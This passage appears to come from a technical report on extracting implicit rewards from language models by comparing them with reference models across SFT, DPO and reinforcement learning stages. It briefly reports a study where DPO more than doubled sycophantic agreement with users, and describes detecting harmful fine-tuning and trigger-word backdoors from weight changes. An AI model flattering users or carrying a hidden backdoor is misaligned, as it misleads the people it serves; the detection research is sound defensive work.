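Some preference methods do without a reward and look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that these objectives imply updating the reference during training. In one construction, each step mixes the current policy with a fixed reference by averaging their log-probabilities, then raises each response according to w(y), the probability that raters prefer it to a response from the mixture:

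π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ) · exp(η·w_k(y))

This is the penalised mirror step with the win rate w(y) in place of the reward. If training converges, β·log(π/π_ref) equals w(y) minus a constant, so the formula recovers win rates up to that constant.

Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 0, 1 and 1 for A, B and C. B then beats A 73.1% of the time and C 50% of the time. B's win rate is 0.231 higher than A's whatever the mixture, so the extracted gap is 0.231 instead of 1. The ranking is still correct, but with only two reward levels the extracted gap can never exceed 0.5, however large the true gap is.

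Win rates can also hide cyclic preferences. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If the reference gives the three equal probability, the equilibrium does too, so every extracted reward is zero even though raters had a clear preference in every pair.

### Several references at once

Developers can also penalise departure from several models together, giving model i a weight α_i, with the weights adding up to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum. The weighted sum of KL divergences depends on the references only through the weighted average of their log-probabilities, so that average takes the place of log π_ref:

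r = β·Σ_i α_i·log(π/π_ref,i) + a constant for each prompt

Inverting against only one reference adds the differences between the reference models to the extracted reward. In the A, B and C example with β = 0.5, suppose the penalty is split equally between the first reference and a second with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Inverting against the first alone gives B a reward 1.17 higher than A's and C a reward 1.72 higher than A's, when both gaps should be 1.

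If the penalty is the forward KL, the optimum depends instead on the ordinary weighted average of the references' probabilities. An earlier method maximised a lower bound on the reverse-KL objective, and its optimum uses the weighted harmonic mean. An investigator therefore needs to know both which references the developers used and how they combined them.

### What saved checkpoints resolve

Under hard replacement, an investigator with a checkpoint from every reference update knows which reference each round used. They can invert each round using the previous round's final policy as the reference and, given that round's β, recover its reward. Evenly spaced checkpoints are enough only if they coincide with the updates. With soft updates, the investigator needs the averaged reference or every policy that went into it.

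Comparing several rounds can also help show whether the reward changed, which a single pair of models can't do. If the reward stayed the same and every round was exact, the gaps between responses should keep the same proportions from round to round. In the example where the developers penalised B in round 4, the gap between B and A changes sign while the gap between C and A stays the same. In a real run, incomplete training could also disturb the proportions, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the reward had changed.

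## Supervised, preference and safety training in sequence

Repeated rounds of reward training share one inversion formula. But most released models also go through different kinds of training. They are trained to imitate examples, then on pairs of responses, and then on scores. The log-ratio between the first and last models is the sum of the changes from all these stages, only some of which correspond to rewards.

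### Two published pipelines

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models along with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers and comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. (Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) announces a newer 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.)

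| Stage | Starting model | Data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Olmo 3 Base | About 2.3 million examples, with reasoning from models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Negative log-probability of the example response |
| DPO | SFT model | 200,000 pairs, each preferring a response from Qwen3 32B to one from Qwen3 0.6B | DPO loss |
| Reinforcement learning | DPO model | About 105,000 prompts in maths, code, instruction following and chat, with scores from verifiers or a judge model | GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation |

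None of these stages ended at a known optimum. Ai2 made the SFT model by averaging the weights of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates, so neither run produced the final weights. It used benchmark scores to choose the amount of DPO training, because adding preference data eventually lowered them. Olmo 3 Think 32B had 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 Think continued the same run to 2,300 steps, and its scores were still rising when Ai2 stopped for lack of computing power.

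Ai2 also makes an Instruct model that answers without visible reasoning. Its training starts from the Think SFT model and adds another round of SFT, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The total log-ratio from the base model to Instruct therefore includes the effects of training on long reasoning that the finished model no longer produces.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, describes a pipeline that returns to the base model halfway through.

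| Stage | Starting model | Data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First SFT | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Thousands of long worked solutions | Negative log-probability |
| 2. Reasoning training | Stage 1 model | Maths, code and logic problems, with automatic checks and a reward for keeping to one language | GRPO |
| 3. Second SFT | DeepSeek-V3-Base again | About 600,000 selected reasoning responses, sampled from the stage 2 model, and 200,000 other examples | Negative log-probability |
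| 4. General training | Stage 3 model | Reasoning problems with automatic checks, and general prompts with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness | GRPO |

The weights from stages 1 and 2 never reach the final model. Their influence comes through the examples in stage 3. If the stage 3 model copied the selected reasoning responses perfectly, its probability for a response would be proportional to π_2(y)·a(y), where π_2 is the stage 2 policy and a(y) is the chance that DeepSeek's filter accepts the response. So

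log(π_3/π_base) = log(π_2/π_base) + log a(y) − a constant for each prompt

The first term reintroduces the changes from stages 1 and 2. The second term makes the filter look like a reward. If the filter rejects every wrong answer, a(y) is zero for those answers and their apparent penalty is infinite, whatever reward they received in stage 2.

### What the log-ratio means at each stage

SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples. Write p_data for the distribution from which the examples come. Apart from a constant, the loss is KL(p_data‖π), which is lowest when π equals p_data. At that point,

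log(π_SFT/π_start) = log(p_data/π_start)

This likelihood ratio measures how much more likely a response is in the data than under the starting model. The table shows SFT on the same data applied to two different starting models.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of examples | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First starting model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Log-ratio after SFT | −0.18 | −0.18 | 0.92 |
| Second starting model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
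| Log-ratio after SFT | 0.92 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

Reading these log-ratios as rewards would put C first in one case and A first in the other, although both runs used the same examples and produced the same model. In penalised reward training, by contrast, a different reference leads to a different optimum, but the log-ratio still gives the same reward.

Ai2 did not base Olmo 3 Think's DPO pairs on judgements of the responses. It always preferred the strong Qwen model's response to the weak one's. Let p_L and p_S be the probabilities under the large and small Qwen models. When two responses y₁ and y₂ appear as a pair, the odds that the large model wrote y₁ are

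p_L(y₁)·p_S(y₂) / ( p_L(y₂)·p_S(y₁) )

These are also the odds that the label prefers y₁. Their logarithm is the difference between log(p_L/p_S) for the two responses, so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly with log(p_L/p_S) as the reward. If DPO reached its optimum on unlimited pairs of this kind, then

β·log(π_DPO/π_SFT) = log(p_L/p_S) − a constant for each prompt

The extracted reward would be the log-ratio between two other models, and it would favour anything the larger model does more than the smaller one, such as writing long responses. Ettinger and colleagues found this difference in length and, for Instruct, limited it to 100 tokens in chat pairs.

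Preference training may also increase agreement with the user as a side effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in the Olmo 3 7B pipeline that combines strong-and-weak pairs with pairs ranked by GPT-4.1, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the strong-and-weak pairs led to more sycophancy than training only on the ranked pairs. A reward for agreement extracted from the Olmo model would describe its behavior correctly, but it would be wrong to infer that Ai2 intended to reward agreement.

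How much the DPO stage contributes to the total log-ratio depends on its β, and developers choose very different values. *WildTrace* (2026) reran Olmo 3's stages with β = 5 for DPO, while *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used 0.01 with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At the optimum, a preference with log-odds of 1 adds 0.2 to the total when β = 5 and 100 when β = 0.01.

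Only the reinforcement learning stage trained directly on scores. Without a KL penalty, the size of its log-ratio depends on how long it ran. For the 7B Think model, Ai2 removed problems that the DPO model solved more than 62.5% of the time, so a flat log-ratio on an easy problem may mean only that the problem was not in the training set.

### Different histories with the same final model

Even if every stage is penalised reward training and reaches its optimum, the individual stages can't be identified from the first and last models alone. For example, suppose answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first stage gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 1, with a penalty weight of β = 0.5. A safety stage then uses the resulting policy as its reference and gives rewards of 0, 0 and −1, with β = 1.

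| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, r/β | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy after the first stage | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 |
| Safety stage, r/β | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Final policy | 0.194 | 0.718 | 0.088 |

The total is the sum of the two stages, by the telescoping identity. A single stage with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5 at β = 0.5 has the same total, so it produces the same final policy. An investigator who inverts that policy against the first model with β = 0.5 gets a reward for C halfway between those for A and B, which matches neither stage.

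Other training histories would produce the same policy. The developers could have run the safety stage first, or multiplied both its rewards and its β by ten. They might never have penalised C. A first stage with rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for A, B and C at β = 0.5, followed by a bonus of 1 for C at β = 1, also gives totals of 0, 2 and 1. SFT on examples in which A, B and C make up 19.4%, 71.8% and 8.8% would reach the same policy without any reward.

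A checkpoint saved between the stages rules out most of these alternatives, as it does with repeated rounds. It would show that the last stage discouraged C, but not whether that stage used a reward or a set of examples to do so.

### Supervised training as reward learning

Wang and colleagues argue that SFT also learns an implicit reward, in the same form as DPO's, so it is not sharply distinct from reward training.

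A short derivation shows why this is possible. Suppose the people who wrote the examples behaved like the KL-regularised optimum for some unknown reward. The reward that best explains their examples maximises the average of

log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

This expression is log π(y) for the policy that is optimal under r. Every policy with positive probabilities is optimal under some reward, so searching over rewards is the same as searching over policies. The best fit is therefore the policy that maximises the SFT objective, the average log π(y).

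Wang and colleagues use a longer derivation. They start from a policy that should match the distribution of the examples without moving far from the reference, and measure the mismatch by total variation distance. They then rewrite the problem as a search for a reward and substitute the closed-form optimum. The rewritten problem applies a function called a convex conjugate to the reward, and they take this function to be the identity. For total variation in its standard form, this holds only for rewards between −½ and ½. At β = 0.01, log-ratios that span more than 100 on one prompt would break this condition, which the shorter derivation doesn't need.

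The argument is mathematically valid, but its reward depends on the assumption that people writing example answers start with the base model's habits and depart from them only where the reward outweighs the penalty. People don't write this way. If the writers answered as they normally would, the term −log π_start in the log-ratio describes the model's habits and doesn't measure what the writers valued. β is also arbitrary, since it multiplies the whole SFT objective and changing it rescales the extracted reward without changing the best policy.

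Wang and colleagues point out that the reference drops out of the training because its term doesn't depend on the policy, so nothing keeps the policy close to the reference. They suggest a smaller learning rate as a substitute for the missing penalty. In one comparison, this raised the win rate after a later DPO stage from 15.6% to 21.5%. They also derive losses from other measures of mismatch that keep the reference in the update, and these added as much as 4 percentage points.

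On this view, the total log-ratio is a well-defined composite, whatever mixture of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning produced it. It could be used as the reward in a single stage of penalised training to reproduce the final model from the base.

### Whether the total predicts behaviour on new prompts

A reward is more useful than a list of probability changes if it can also predict what the model will do on other prompts. Calculating the total log-ratio on a prompt requires running the final model on that prompt, so the result isn't a prediction. A real test would fit a reward function to the log-ratios on some prompts and use it to predict the final model's behavior on others.

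Such a prediction can fail even if every stage was exact. Suppose the safety stage in the example penalised C only on prompts about medicines. On cooking prompts, the totals for A, B and C are 0, 2 and 2. For a medicine prompt with the same reference probabilities, a reward fitted to these totals would predict a probability of 0.208 for C, but the true probability is 0.088. The fit can succeed only if it includes prompts that went through the same stages as the new ones. SFT's part of the total also contains −log π_base, so the fitted reward has to reproduce the base model's peculiarities on each new prompt as well as the preferences in the data.

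Wang and colleagues describe experiments on learning rates, alternative losses and whether a model's logits estimate the quality of a partial response. A model could pass all of these checks even if a reward fitted on one set of prompts failed on another, so they don't settle whether the total generalises. For now, there is much better evidence that the total is well defined than that it generalises.

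### Later stages that erase earlier ones

By the telescoping identity, exact stages of penalised reward training give the same result in any order. Order matters when one stage is SFT, because the SFT optimum doesn't depend on the starting model. Suppose one stage is SFT on examples in which A, B and C have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and another is reward training with rewards of 0, 1 and 1 at β = 0.5. The final probabilities are 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44 if SFT comes first, but 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 if it comes last, the same as with no reward training.

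On-policy distillation has the same property. It trains a student model on its own responses to match a teacher's token probabilities, and at the optimum the student equals the teacher. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-14B into Qwen3-4B-Base and measured average accuracy over six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. A student first trained with reinforcement learning fell from 38.5% to 28.4% during distillation. A student that went straight to distillation ended at 29.2%, so almost none of the gain from reinforcement learning remained.

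The student's accuracy fell even as it kept moving closer to the teacher, which was 3.6 points more accurate than the student had been at the start. Full convergence should have raised accuracy, so the decline came from the path training took. A short SFT stage on the teacher's correct solutions worked better as preparation, raising accuracy under distillation from 33.6% to 35.4% and preventing the later decline.

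Forgetting can do more than undo the earlier training stage. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with GRPO, then on 25,000 coding examples with SFT.

| | MATH500 (maths) | MBPP+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| After maths training | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| After coding SFT | 42.3% | 62.5% |

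The final model was worse at maths than the original. If the maths figures were probabilities of a correct answer to one prompt, the log-odds would rise by 0.73 in the first stage and fall by 1.31 in the second, a net change of −0.58. The developers had rewarded correct answers and then trained on something else, but an investigator with only the original and final models would conclude that they had penalised correct answers.

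The same team trained models to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and then ran SFT on the school maths problems in GSM8K. The safety reward fell as KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, although nothing in the maths data favoured complying with harmful requests. This happened in Mistral and in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, though the larger models lost less. Most of the fine-tuning settings they tried moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, or 4 to 60 nats over a 200-token response, and helpfulness also collapsed at the upper end of that range.

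Sabbaghi and colleagues propose a method called FRPO to make the first stage survive. It maximises the lowest expected reward that any policy within a given KL distance could have, so that later training has less to destroy. In practice, this replaces the expected reward with

−λ·log( average of exp(−r/λ) under π )

where a small λ puts more weight on the worst responses and a very large λ gives ordinary GRPO. With λ = 2, accuracy on MATH500 after the coding stage was 64.5% instead of 42.3%, and the coding score was almost the same, at 62.4%. The total change in maths then has the right sign.

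FRPO also needs a different inversion formula. With an exact reverse KL penalty, setting the derivative of its objective to zero gives

β·log(π/π_ref) = −λ·exp(−r/λ)/M + a constant for each prompt

where M is the average of exp(−r/λ) under the final policy. The logarithmic formula still ranks responses correctly, but it stretches the gaps between low rewards. For rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the lower gap would look 1.3 times as large as the upper one with λ = 2. With λ = 0.2, the value the researchers chose for safety training, it would look 12 times as large.

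Olmo 3's published scores show a milder mixture of loss and gain. These are for the 32B Think model.

| | SFT | DPO | 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Reinforcement learning removed the whole chat gain from DPO, but the policy can't have returned to the SFT model, because the other scores changed so much. Safety rose by 18 points during a stage whose prompts covered maths, code, instruction following and chat. Some of the chat prompts may have involved unsafe requests, but the rise doesn't show that Ai2 had a separate reward for safety.

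Ettinger and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the 7B model with and without the DPO stage. On average over ten benchmarks, DPO alone added 2.6 points to the SFT score, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, close to their sum. Individual benchmarks followed this pattern less closely. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, reinforcement learning lowered the score by 3.1 points when it followed SFT and raised it by 1.6 when it followed DPO. Each figure comes from one run, and GPQA scores vary by about 1.5 points between runs. Still, the effect of a reward on a model may depend on the stages before it, a dependence that a sum of separate rewards can't represent.

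### Identifying a stage from changes in the weights

Log-ratios describe changes in probabilities, but an investigator with both sets of weights can also compare the weights directly. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, used differences in weights to detect whether SFT had taught a model to comply with harmful requests. Their method, TRACE, needs neither responses from the model nor its training data.

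TRACE requires a trusted copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. The investigator fine-tunes this copy many times, each time on only harmful compliance, only refusals or only ordinary tasks, and averages the weight changes for each kind of training. TRACE then finds the combination of these averages that comes closest to the unknown model's weight change. The score is the share of that combination that comes from harmful compliance.

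To test it, Bao and colleagues trained 760 models from four starting models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying the proportion of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. Within each family, the score ranked the models almost perfectly by that proportion, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. In a control experiment, pairs of models were trained on the same harmful prompts, one to comply and the other to refuse. The score rose with the share of harmful prompts only for the models trained to comply, so it depends on the behaviour in the examples as well as their subject.

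On new prompts, the score also correlated with how often attacks elicited harmful responses, with a rank correlation between 0.72 and 0.93 depending on the model family. This is some evidence that a summary of a training change can predict behaviour outside the training data, though only for one broad kind of behaviour.

TRACE recovers a category of training and its relative strength. It doesn't recover a reward, which assigns a number to each response, so two models with the same TRACE score could prefer different harmful replies to the same request. The score also isn't a direct estimate of the proportion of harmful examples, because its scale varies between model families.

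The method also depends on having references for the right categories. Bao and colleagues tested it on models with a backdoor, which produce toxic text only when a trigger word appears. They measured how often a backdoored model would score above a clean one. With the original references, the rate was 0.23, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding examples of backdoor training to the references raised it to 0.72.

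Weight changes add up across stages just as log-ratios do, so using an earlier starting model would mix changes from the harmful stage with those from earlier stages. One of the four starting models, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, had already undergone SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. TRACE did not have to account for those stages because the researchers had the exact model from just before the harmful training. They tested only SFT, leaving reinforcement learning and pipelines with several unknown stages to future work.

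## Unknown and substitute reference models

TRACE works only with the exact model from just before the harmful training, and the inversion formula also needs the exact reference. Outsiders often don't have it, either because they don't know which model the developers used or because the developers never released it. An investigator can substitute another model or leave the reference out, but either choice adds an error that can be larger than the reward.

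### The error from a substitute

Write π_sub for the substitute reference. The extracted reward then splits into two parts:

β·log(π/π_sub) = β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log(π_ref/π_sub)

The first term on the right is what the true reference would give, and the second is the error. Only the error's variation between responses to the same prompt matters, because any part common to all of them cancels.

In the example with answers A, B and C and β = 0.5, suppose the investigator uses a substitute that swaps the probabilities of A and B.

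| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reference | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Substitute | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Trained policy | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 |
| Extracted reward, true reference | −0.634 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Error | 0.347 | −0.347 | 0 |
| Extracted reward, substitute | −0.288 | 0.019 | 0.366 |

The gap between B and A falls from 1 to 0.31, and C's reward appears to be 0.35 higher than B's, although both earned the same reward. The substitute makes B look more common before training than it was, so the formula attributes too little of B's final probability to training.

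### Why light training makes the error worse

Training adds r/β to the log-ratio, where β is the effective β of the run. The substitute adds log(π_ref/π_sub), which does not change with the length of training. With little training, the effective β is large, so r/β is small. The table shows the results of using the same substitute for policies at different stages of training. The correct gaps are always 1 for B over A and 0 for C over B.

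| Effective β | Log-ratio of B over A from training | Same, from the substitute | Extracted gap, B over A | Extracted gap, C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | −1.39 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.39 | −0.39 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.39 | −1.77 | 1.39 |

Once the effective β exceeds 0.72, the formula ranks A above B.

A much smaller mismatch can have the same effect in a real run. In the most lightly trained looped language models, the log-ratio for correct answers would exceed that for wrong ones by only about 0.04. A substitute reference model that put the odds of a correct answer 5% too high would reverse the sign. Two models from the same family can easily differ by more than that on a single word.

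### Leaving the reference out

Without a reference model, an investigator can rank responses by log π alone, which assumes that every response was equally likely before training. The error is β·log π_ref, which contains all the starting model's biases, including the low probability it assigns to long responses.

Yang and colleagues analyzed Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of preference pairs, with β = 0.1. The reward gap divided by β averaged 0.20, while the reference's own log-probability gap between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.69. At the exact optimum, the full formula would rank every pair correctly, but the policy's probabilities alone would rank 45.5% of them wrongly. If a substitute reference misestimated the log-probability gap by even half a percent of that standard deviation, the error would be larger than the average contribution from the reward.

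Omitting the reference reduces accuracy less when training has moved the policy further. Liu and colleagues ran DPO at different values of β, where a lower β lets the policy move further. The log-ratio ranked more validation pairs correctly than the policy's own probability did, but its lead shrank when β was lowered from 0.1 to 0.005, from 22 percentage points to 6 for Mistral 7B and from 31 to 7 for Tulu 2 7B. Before DPO, both models gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 44% of pairs, slightly worse than chance.

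### Benchmark tests

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report the widest test of missing reference models in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Their benchmark, RewardBench, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses to a prompt higher. Guessing would give 50%. They used the log-ratios of 14 DPO models as rewards, then repeated the test with the policy's probabilities alone. The last four columns below show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, by type of prompt for five of the models.

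| Model | Accuracy with reference | Without | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8% | 62.9% | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B DPO | 78.0% | 62.5% | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 70.4% | 62.4% | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |
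| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3% | 66.8% | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

Overall accuracy fell for all 14 models, by 4.5 to 18.0 points. For ten of them, the fall was largest on safety prompts, and the average fall there was 28 points. In many safety pairs, the better response is a refusal and the worse one is harmful text. Accuracy would drop this way if preference training had made refusals much more likely than before, but still less likely than the harmful text.

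Reasoning scores rose in 11 models. Many of the reasoning pairs contain correct code and a version with a bug, and the two often differ by only a token or two. A language model may find the buggy version less likely simply because it has read a lot of working code, and that knowledge stays in the score unless the investigator divides by the reference. Inversion should show what training changed, but benchmark accuracy measures whether a score picks good responses. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the investigator has recovered the reward more accurately.

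The Qwen models also gained 25 to 36 points on ordinary chat. On the main leaderboard, with a reference, they had scored only 54% to 62% on ordinary chat, while the Tulu 2 models scored at least 95%. One possible explanation is that the benchmark used the wrong reference for Qwen. Lambert and colleagues report that the documentation for the Qwen chat models and Mixtral says only that they were "trained with DPO", without identifying the reference.

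Using a deliberately wrong reference, a base model similar to the true one, reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. That is worse than using no reference, which left overall accuracy between 60% and 67%. A wrong reference can do more harm because it removes much of the general knowledge that helps a language model recognise good answers, while adding its own peculiarities.

A second test, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), used harder pairs. GPT-4o wrote most of the better and worse responses, so that they differed more in small content errors than in writing quality. Liu, Yao and colleagues scored DPO models trained on four preference datasets, with and without their reference model, Tulu 2 13B. To score them without the reference, they set its probability to 1 for every response. They also tested conventional reward models trained on the same datasets.

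| Training data | DPO model with reference | DPO model without | Conventional reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 54.4% | 60.1% |
| StackExchange | 59.9% | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 44.6% | 54.1% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The DPO models beat the conventional ones on all four datasets with the reference model but lost on all four without it. Their scores dropped by 6 to 14 points, which is substantial because even the best score was only 12 points above guessing. Two of the models did worse than guessing without the reference.

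Both sets of results date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison for models from 2025 or 2026. The size of the loss may well differ for newer models, particularly those trained with long reinforcement learning.

Low accuracy doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences, scored the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B by its log-ratio to the SFT model. That log-ratio ranked only 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for a conventional reward model of the same size.

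Inversion can fail because of how DPO learns. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. With the correct reference, the log-ratio ranked the original replies perfectly, but when the researchers reworded the replies, it ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. Conventional reward models trained on the same data ranked the reworded replies perfectly. The log-ratio depended on the exact words in the training replies, and no choice of reference would have corrected that.

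### Why the true reference may be missing

Many developers release only a base model and a finished assistant. If the assistant was trained with DPO from an unreleased SFT model, using the base model as the reference adds β·log(π_SFT/π_base) to every extracted reward, so the whole effect of supervised training looks like part of the preference reward. A reference that changed during training causes the same problem if the developers didn't save each version.

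The reference need not be the starting model. Liu and colleagues also ran DPO with stronger models as references. Mistral 7B scored 20.25 on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as its reference, and 16.25 with its own starting model. An investigator who assumed that the starting model was the reference in a run like the first would unknowingly be using a substitute.

Developers also merge models by averaging their weights. Ai2 merged two SFT checkpoints this way before the DPO stage of Olmo 3 Think, so the true reference was the merged model, not either checkpoint. Merging after preference training is harder to undo. If two policies have different references, and averaging the policies' weights roughly averages their log-probabilities, the matching reference is found by averaging the two references' log-probabilities.

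An investigator with the right reference weights can still compute the wrong probabilities by using a different chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Changing the template changes the prompt, and therefore π_ref(y|x). In Liu and colleagues' Mistral models, DPO lowered the probability of the marker that ends a response more than that of any other token that appeared at least 100 times. An investigator who leaves this marker out when scoring responses may miss a large part of what training did.

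Models with different tokenisers cannot be compared token by token, but they can be compared on whole responses, because each model can score the same text in its own tokens. Liu and colleagues trained Tulu 2 7B with Llama 3 70B Instruct, which has a different tokeniser, as the reference, and the score still rose slightly, from 10.46 to 11.17. Comparing whole responses this way is not quite exact, because several token sequences can spell the same text and software normally scores only one of them.

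Inference systems, the programs that run a finished model, also round their calculations differently. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so rounding can move a logit of about 20 by as much as 0.06. If the log-probabilities from two systems differ by 0.01 per token, the total difference over a 500-token response is about 0.2 if the signs are random and 5 if they are all the same. Running both models in the same software at the same precision removes some of this error. An investigator can measure the difference between two systems by running one model in both and calculating its log-ratio to itself, which should be zero.

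### Comparing several candidate references

An investigator who doesn't know the reference can repeat the extraction with every plausible candidate and see which conclusions hold for all of them. The base model, any published SFT checkpoints and averages of these are natural choices. The table shows the results for the example policy, with the true reference as the first of three candidates.

| Candidate's probabilities for A, B and C | B over A | C over A | C over B |
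|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

B and C beat A with every candidate reference model, so that result doesn't depend on which one we choose. The gap between C and B ranges from 0 to 0.35 across the candidates, so we can't tell whether training favoured C over B.

These ranges are guaranteed to contain the value that the true reference would give if the true reference is one of the candidates. The guarantee also holds if the true reference's log-probabilities are, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted average of the candidates' log-probabilities, because the extracted gap is then the same weighted average of the gaps in the table. If every candidate is wrong in the same direction, the true value can lie outside the range.

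The log-ratio also shows, without requiring β, how wrong a candidate would have to be to reverse a ranking. If one response leads another by a log-ratio of L, the order reverses only if the true reference's odds for the leading response over the other are more than e^L times the candidate's. With the last candidate in the table, B leads A by 0.61, so an error of a factor of 1.8 could reverse the order. With a lead of 5, it would take an error of a factor of 148.

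It also helps to compare the candidate reference models with each other. If log(π/π_sub) varies no more across responses than the log-ratio between two plausible references does, the investigator has no good evidence that the variation comes from training.

Choosing the candidate reference with the best benchmark accuracy would be a mistake, since leaving out the reference raised most of the reasoning scores on RewardBench. Choosing the candidate closest to the policy is more sensible, because training usually starts from the reference. But a checkpoint from partway through the same training run would be even closer, and using it would hide everything the policy had learned up to that point.

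Agreement across candidate reference models doesn't show that any of them is the right one. Christian and colleagues' pairings of Llama and Gemma models also agreed with one another, although none of the Llama models was trained from a Gemma model.

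## Response length and sums over tokens

Even with the correct reference model, an extracted reward can depend on how long a response is. Because token probabilities multiply, a response's log-ratio is a sum with one term for each token:

log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) )

Here y_t is token t and y_<t is the tokens before it in the response. Suppose training raised the log-probability of tokens in typical responses by an average of 0.01 nats, for reasons unrelated to the reward. The log-ratio then rises by 1 nat for a 100-token response and by 4 nats for a 400-token response. At β = 0.1, the extracted reward is 0.3 higher for the longer response, even if the developers scored both equally.

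### Where the drift comes from

Training can't raise the probability of every token at a position, because those probabilities must sum to one. But an investigator scores only the tokens that occur in actual responses, and training may have made most of those more likely.

The log-ratio summed over a response tends to drift upward with length if the policy generated the response, and downward if the reference model did. When the policy samples the next token, that token's expected log-ratio is the reverse KL at that position, which is never negative. When the reference model samples it, the expected log-ratio is minus the forward KL, which is never positive.

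In their 2024 paper on token-level rewards, Rafailov and colleagues use the result for the reference's responses to explain why DPO often lowers the extracted rewards of both preferred and rejected responses. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before DPO, which makes those responses typical of the reference. When the researchers skipped this step, the average extracted reward showed little trend.

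At the exact optimum, the per-token terms sum to r/β minus a constant, regardless of response length. This gives a rough check on real models. If a verifier reward lies between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the sums for two responses to the same prompt can differ by at most 10 nats at the optimum. A drift of 0.01 nats per token exceeds that limit once the responses differ in length by more than 1,000 tokens.

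### Telling drift from a reward for length

The developers may also have rewarded length, either deliberately or because their raters preferred longer answers. At β = 0.1, a reward of 0.001 per token changes the total log-ratio by the same amount as a drift of 0.01 nats per token, so we can't distinguish them from the totals alone.

The investigator can remove both by comparing responses to the same prompt that have the same number of tokens. Suppose a helpful 400-token answer has an extracted reward 0.35 higher than an unhelpful 100-token answer. If its reward is only 0.05 higher than that of an unhelpful 400-token answer, length accounts for most of the original gap.

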